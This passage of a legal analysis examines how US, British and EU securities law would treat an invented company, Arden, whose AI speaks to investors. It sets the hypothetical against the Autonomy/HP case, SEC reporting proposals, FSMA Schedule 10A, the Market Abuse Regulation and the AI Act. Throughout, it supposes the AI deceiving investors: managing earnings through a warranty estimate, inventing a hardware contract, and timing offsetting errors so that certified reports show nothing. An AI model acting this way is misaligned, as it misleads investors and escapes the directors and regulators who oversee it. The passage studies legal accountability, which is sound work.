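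These certificates don't cover most of what Arden's AI tells investors:

| Communication | Outside accountant's role | Executives certify it | SEC receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Audits the accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly report | Reviews the accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Results press release | None required | No | Yes |
| Earnings call | None required | No | Not routinely |
| Answer to one investor | None required | No | No |

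The managed number would end up in a certified report. The false contract might never appear in one if the AI mentioned it only on the call. The one-sided explanation could appear both in the report and on the call, since quarterly reports include management's discussion of the results. But the AI could save its most persuasive version for the call.

Disclosure controls cover a little more than certificates do. They are mainly meant to get important information to management in time for the company's official reports, but the SEC applied them to Musk's tweets because Tesla had told investors to look for news there. The SEC could make a similar argument about an AI that Arden had named as its contact for investors.

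The record-keeping rules for conversations are weak. The duty to keep accurate books covers transactions and assets. Brokers must keep their business messages for years, but listed companies have no similar general duty. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, so Arden couldn't delete the AI's messages once it expected an investigation. Until then, a routine policy of deleting them after 30 days could be lawful.

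Those messages would make good evidence. The SEC had to reconstruct AT&T's calls from internal emails and analysts' notes. Nearly every analyst who testified either didn't specifically remember what the callers said or explained that their notes mixed their own thoughts with the callers' statements. A complete record of the AI's conversations would quickly settle most such disputes, if Arden had kept it.

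### Two certified reports instead of four

In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S. The form would contain the same types of information as a quarterly report but cover six months (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Companies would still file an annual report. Any company that now files quarterly reports could choose the new system, though the SEC asked whether to limit it to smaller or newer companies (Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

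The SEC wants companies to choose how often to report, based on what suits them and their investors. It also expects the change to cut compliance costs and free up managers' time, which could persuade more companies to go public and stay public, according to American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* (2026). Arden would have two fewer reports to prepare each year. If it also stopped announcing quarterly profit, it would have fewer forecasts to meet and fewer reasons to look for an extra tenth of a cent.

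Many companies would probably keep announcing quarterly results. The SEC expects pressure from markets, contracts and investors to encourage this, according to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. The SEC also asked whether an independent accountant should review these voluntary announcements. Without a review, a company could publish a first-quarter profit that no accountant had checked and no executive had certified.

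Arden's AI could take advantage of this by cutting the warranty estimate enough to report 49.5 cents in the first quarter, then adding the same amount back in the second. The two errors would cancel out, so the six-month profit on Form 10-S would be correct and the executives could certify it truthfully. The first-quarter press release would still be false, and the SEC could still act on it, but the certified report would contain no sign of the problem.

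Internal figures could also stay secret for longer. A large company has to file a quarterly report within 40 days of the quarter's end, so results for January to March come out by 10 May. Form 10-S would have the same 40-day limit, but the period would end on 30 June, so the deadline would be 9 August. If Arden announced nothing in between, its AI could answer investors' questions for 131 days after the first quarter ended with access to results that they hadn't seen. Regulation FD would stay the same and would cover more of the information available to the AI, but investors would have fewer official figures to check its answers against.

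The public comment period ended on 6 July, and the plan was still a proposal in early October. It had drawn more opposition than any previous federal rule proposal, according to *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (Zach, 2026).

Other proposals would shorten the reports themselves. One from 19 May would let most public companies use lighter disclosure rules that now apply only to some (Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026)). On 13 November the SEC proposed executive pay rules that would focus mainly on the chief executive and finance chief and require fewer tables. Companies must follow the existing rules in the meantime (Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026)).

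Pay tables help investors work out what an executive gains from a higher share price. Arden's AI has no salary or share options. Its nearest equivalent to a pay incentive is the board's instruction to support the share price, which neither the current pay rules nor the proposed ones would require Arden to publish.

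## Autonomy and the rules in Britain and the European Union

If Arden also listed its shares in London and Frankfurt, its earnings calls would come under British and European Union law. Both differ from US law in how they treat a false statement that nobody at the company knew was false. In the best-known British case, about the software company Autonomy, a judge found that the two most important executives did know about the company's false statements.

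### "Pure software"

Autonomy's software could search emails, recordings and other material that doesn't fit neatly into a database. By 2011 it was Britain's largest software company by market value, with annual revenue of about $900 million. Hewlett-Packard (HP), the US computer maker, wanted to move from hardware into software, where profit margins are much higher. It bought Autonomy in 2011 for $11.1 billion and wrote down its value by $8.8 billion within a year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). HP companies then sued Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, and its finance chief, Sushovan Hussain.

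Autonomy presented itself to investors as a "pure software company". *Summary of Conclusions of Mr Justice Hildyard*, by the trial judge (Hildyard, 2022), explains that it also resold over $100 million of ordinary computer hardware, usually at a loss. Autonomy included the proceeds in its software revenue without saying so, and the hardware revenue covered shortfalls against the market's forecasts.

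Loss-making sales could help because investors were watching revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods. Take an invented company that needs $220 million of revenue to meet its forecast. It sells $200 million of software, which cost $20 million to supply, so its gross margin is 90%. It then buys hardware for $22 million and resells it for $20 million. If it records the hardware as a cost of goods, its gross margin is:

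(220 − 20 − 22) ÷ 220 ≈ 81%

Analysts would ask why a software company's margin had dropped by nine points. If it records the hardware as a marketing expense instead, the margin is:

(220 − 20) ÷ 220 ≈ 91%

The company has lost $2 million on the hardware either way, but in the second version it seems to have met its forecast by selling software. Autonomy also recorded hardware costs as marketing expenses. It got its auditor, Deloitte, to approve this by saying that the hardware deals were meant to win software orders, a claim that Hildyard called a pretence.

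The story and the figures therefore supported each other. Investors who believed that Autonomy sold only software took all its revenue as evidence of demand for software, and the story became more believable as revenue kept meeting forecasts. Disclosing the hardware sales would have undermined both the story and the figures that supported it.

When its main hardware supplier pulled back, Autonomy relied more on friendly resellers. HP challenged 37 of its deals with them. A reseller would sign a large contract at the very end of a quarter, usually on the day Autonomy noticed a shortfall, and Autonomy would record the revenue immediately. If no final customer appeared, Autonomy might waive the debt, or buy something it didn't need from the reseller so that the reseller could pay.

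Autonomy's description of its "OEM" revenue was more like Arden's one-sided explanation. Original equipment manufacturers (OEMs) built Autonomy's software into their own products and paid royalties on each sale, so investors expected this income to continue. But a substantial part of what Autonomy called OEM revenue came from one-off sales to other customers. HP accepted that these sales were real. Calling them OEM revenue was misleading because it implied that the income would continue.

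HP lost on four other transactions because accountants could reasonably disagree about how to record them. The same reasoning might protect a set of estimates that Arden's AI had picked in order to reach 49.5 cents, if each estimate was reasonable, but not the warranty cut.

### What the truth would have cost

To set the damages, Hildyard had to decide what HP would have paid if Autonomy had described itself accurately. He concluded that HP would still have bought it, for £23 a share instead of £25.50. HP had valued the benefits of combining the two businesses at almost $7.8 billion, and accurate accounts would have lowered that only slightly.

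HP's loss was £646 million on most of the shares and £52 million on those it bought from Lynch and Hussain, according to the High Court's *Autonomy Corporation and others v Lynch and another Press Summary* (2025). The total is just under 10% of the purchase price. HP had claimed about $5 billion. Under the same approach, investors misled by Arden's false contract would recover 40 cents a share rather than 50.

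A US jury acquitted Lynch of criminal charges in June 2024. He died when his yacht sank two months later, before the damages ruling. The acquittal is consistent with the civil judgment against him, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim.

In March 2026 Hildyard added $236 million of interest, according to the Law Gazette. He also refused Lynch's estate permission to appeal in *ACL Netherlands BV & Ors v Jeremy Vaughan Sandelson & Ors* (2026). The estate then asked the Court of Appeal, and *Slaget om 920 miljoner pund* (Colliander, 2026) reported that in August the court gave it permission to appeal on 4 of its 14 grounds. These concern whether Lynch knew about the false accounting, how Hildyard calculated the damages, and which exchange rates he used. The estate owes about £920 million and is worth an estimated £500 million, so even a partly successful appeal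 could matter a lot to HP. The case will probably continue into 2027.

### A director has to know

HP's largest claim relied on section 90A of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act and on Schedule 10A, which contains the details. The schedule's main paragraph, *Liability of issuer for misleading statement or dishonest omission*, requires a company to compensate investors who lose money by reasonably relying on false or misleading published information. It covers people who bought, sold or kept their shares, whereas Rule 10b-5 doesn't let investors sue if they only kept theirs.

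But the company is liable only if "a person discharging managerial responsibilities" knew that the statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about it. If the company left out something it had to publish, it is liable only if such a person actually knew that the omission was a dishonest concealment of a material fact.

The Schedule makes only the company liable to investors, and HP by then owned Autonomy, so HP had Autonomy admit liability and then sue Lynch and Hussain to recover the money. Each man was liable only for falsehoods he personally knew about. If the appeal judges decide that Lynch didn't know, Autonomy could still be liable because of what Hussain knew.

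Only directors' knowledge counts under the Schedule's *Supplementary Provisions* (2021), unless a company has no directors, in which case senior executives' knowledge counts. The High Court considered this definition in a 2022 case against the security company G4S, described in Bird & Bird's *Who are “persons discharging managerial responsibility” (PDMR) within an issuer of securities*.

This could matter at a US company like Arden, because finance chiefs in the US often don't sit on the board. If the finance chief alone knew that the warranty estimate was false, Arden might not be liable in Britain. The AI's knowledge almost certainly wouldn't count, even if the AI had a board seat like SKAI's at Samruk-Kazyna, because English law doesn't treat software as a person.

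So if Arden's AI writes the false announcement about the hardware contract, and no director knows or suspects that it is false, investors have no claim under the Schedule. Another paragraph, *Exclusion of certain other liabilities*, generally stops them from suing the company on other grounds, such as negligence, over the same published information. The British statute leaves much less room for argument about whose state of mind counts as the company's than there is in the US, where courts disagree.

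### Recklessness about a machine

Recklessness could fill some of this gap. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English law has treated a false statement as fraudulent if the person making it doesn't care whether it is true. Arden's investors could argue that directors who let an AI speak unsupervised don't care whether its statements are true.

The directors would answer that they cared a great deal and had good reason to think the system was accurate. Under the Schedule, it also matters whether they were reckless about the particular statement, which they never saw. Bathaee's proposal for US law has the same problem.

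The investors' argument would be stronger if the board knew about a more specific danger. Suppose tests had shown that the AI was usually accurate but tended to invent contracts when the company missed a forecast, and the board let it run the call after learning that Arden would miss by a cent. A court could reasonably find the directors reckless because they knew what kind of lie to expect and when, even though they didn't know what the AI would say.

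None of this helps with a pure omission, where liability requires that a director knew about the concealment. Directors who don't read the AI's logs are therefore safer than those who do, and the same is true of officers under the US safe harbour for forecasts.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, has an easier test to meet. Its listing rules require a company to take reasonable care that its official announcements are not misleading, as HSF Kramer (2025) explains in discussing a case over inaccurate figures that Metro Bank published in 2018. Arden could break this rule even if every director honestly believed the AI.

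Punishing a director is harder, because the FCA must show that the director was "knowingly concerned" in the breach. An earlier court decision had required the director to know of all the breach's elements, according to Macfarlanes' *Director liability for Listing Rules breach*. The FCA could show such knowledge at Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. Two of its finance directors had seen warning signs that the company left out of its optimistic announcements, according to A&O Shearman's *Senior individual accountability for market announcements*. In July 2017 Carillion announced a provision larger than its total profits for the previous six years. Arden's AI might log all the warning signs without any director seeing them.

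### Who relied on it

British investors also have to show that they relied on the false information, and they can't use the US presumption that everyone who buys at the market price has done so. In a case against Barclays, the High Court threw out claims by investors who couldn't show that they had read the statements or otherwise knew about them. It let similar claims against Standard Chartered continue, according to RPC's *Statutory securities claims*. The court could have ruled on the point at a trial in October 2026, but the bank settled first (Law360's *Standard Chartered settles £1.5bn FSMA ss 90 and 90A investor claim* (2025)).

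The Barclays approach would make it hard for index funds to prove reliance, because they buy a company's shares whatever the company says. It also raises a new question about investors who use AI. A manager who read an AI summary mentioning Arden's hardware contract can probably claim to have known about the announcement. It is less clear that anyone relied on the announcement if software read it and bought the shares by itself.

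Hildyard faced a related question because HP had used a separate company to buy Autonomy. He attributed HP's reliance to that company because HP was its "controlling mind". An automated fund could make a similar argument, since its managers chose the software and set it to treat company announcements as reliable, but those managers never considered the particular announcement in dispute.

### "Knew, or ought to have known"

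The EU's Market Abuse Regulation largely avoids the problem of finding a guilty director. Article 15 bans market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 defines manipulation to include spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about a share's price, if whoever spread it "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading.

A regulator could therefore ask what Arden ought to have known about its own contracts. Arden could have checked within minutes whether a contract had been signed. It wouldn't matter much whether Arden's AI had lied or made a mistake. The regulator also wouldn't have to show that the share price moved, because a signal that is likely to mislead is enough.

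Britain kept the wording of Articles 12 and 15 when it left the EU. The FCA had already applied an older law with similar wording to the supermarket chain Tesco, which overstated its expected profit in 2014. In 2017 Tesco agreed to pay investors about £85 million in compensation. People below board level knew, or should have known, that the profit figure was wrong, but the FCA didn't suggest that this was true of the board. At Arden there might be nobody at any level who knew, so the FCA would have to rely on what the company ought to have known.

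This standard is close to the negligence test that the US Supreme Court rejected for Rule 10b-5. It is more workable in the EU because enforcement comes mostly from regulators' fines rather than huge investor lawsuits. The maximum fine for a company is at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. Whether investors get compensation depends on national law. In Germany, companies may have to compensate investors for false or late announcements of inside information unless they prove they were not grossly negligent.

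### When silence is unlawful

Article 17 goes further than US law by requiring companies to publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price. US companies can usually wait until their next report to disclose such information, provided they don't mislead anyone in the meantime.

Arden's survey, in which most lost customers blamed its prices, shows the difference. US investors would look for a statement that was misleading in light of the survey. Under Article 17, Arden might have to publish the finding even if its AI had never mentioned builders, depending on whether the survey is precise and important enough to move the share price.

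Arden's shortfall could also be inside information. A company may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it can keep the information secret. From 5 June 2026, the EU's Listing Act added a condition that the delayed information must not contrast with the company's latest public communication on the same matter. If Arden had last told investors to expect 50 cents, it probably couldn't delay publishing a figure of 49.4 that was likely to move the price. Britain has kept the older condition that the delay must not be likely to mislead the public.

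The EU's Listing Act also changed the rules for long negotiations. Arden now has to publish only the final event in its talks with the hardware chain, though it must keep the intermediate steps confidential. In Britain, the talks themselves can still be inside information that Arden must publish or formally delay publishing.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers how an AI system influences people, even if its output is true. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Intent to distort behaviour isn't necessary if the system has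 that effect.

Financial loss can count as significant harm. The Act's explanatory text mentions "financial interests" alongside physical and psychological health. But it is doubtful whether losses from ordinary investor persuasion would qualify. If investors overpaid by 50 cents a share, someone who bought 200 Arden shares lost $100, while a fund that bought 2.5 million lost $1.25 million. Regulators could add up small losses across a group, but they would still have to show that the AI manipulated people rather than just persuaded them. The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

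The false contract is the most likely of Arden's four options to count as deceptive. The one-sided explanation would be much harder to challenge. Akbulut and colleagues' trial suggests that banning manipulative techniques might not reduce an AI's influence much.

Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is more concrete. A company that uses AI to imitate a real person's voice must disclose this clearly, at the latest when listeners first hear it. If Customers Bancorp repeated its cloned presentation for EU investors today, disclosing the cloning half an hour later would be too late. Providers of AI systems that talk to people must also design them to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious. An invented voice that resembles nobody might not be covered by the rule on imitations, but Arden's AI would still have to identify itself when analysts asked it questions.

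Investors can learn from these labels that an AI is speaking, but not that its board told it to support the share price. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so Arden would have to rely on more general rules there when deciding what to disclose about a synthetic voice.

### Arden under three systems

The following table assumes that no person at Arden knew what the AI was doing. The market abuse column covers both the EU and Britain.

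| Conduct | United States | British investors' claims | Market abuse rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed number | Breaks accounting rules; investors must prove scienter | Fail unless a director was reckless | Probably a breach |
| False contract | SEC can allege negligence if Arden was selling shares; investors must prove scienter | Fail unless a director was reckless | Probably a breach |
| One-sided explanation | Probably lawful without contrary evidence | Probably fail | Probably lawful, but Arden may have to publish contrary evidence |
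| Private tailoring of public facts | Probably lawful | Outside Schedule 10A | Uncertain if the answers mislead |
| Early profit figure | Regulation FD applies | Outside Schedule 10A | Probably a breach |

In all three systems, regulators could punish the managed number more easily than investors could sue over it. A European regulator could say that Arden ought to have known it had no new evidence about repairs. The difference would be greater for a forecast of 51 cents that contradicts the AI's own estimate of 46, because the US safe harbour and Schedule 10A might defeat investors' claims, but the market abuse rules contain no similar protection for forecasts.

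Regulators would also have more power over the early profit figure in Europe, where the rules apply no matter who receives the information, unlike Regulation FD, which covers only certain recipients. Outside the normal course of its work, a company generally can't give anyone inside information without also publishing it.

In Britain, Arden's AI could cost the company more by carelessly telling one pension fund about the false contract in private than by announcing it to the whole market. Schedule 10A to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* covers only information that a company publishes through an official news service, or publishes elsewhere after announcing through that service that it is available. A private answer to a fund is neither, so the Schedule's bar on other claims doesn't protect Arden. The fund could try to sue for negligence by arguing that Arden had taken responsibility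 for the accuracy of an answer to its specific question. English courts don't accept that argument easily, but the fund wouldn't need to show that any director knew the answer was false.
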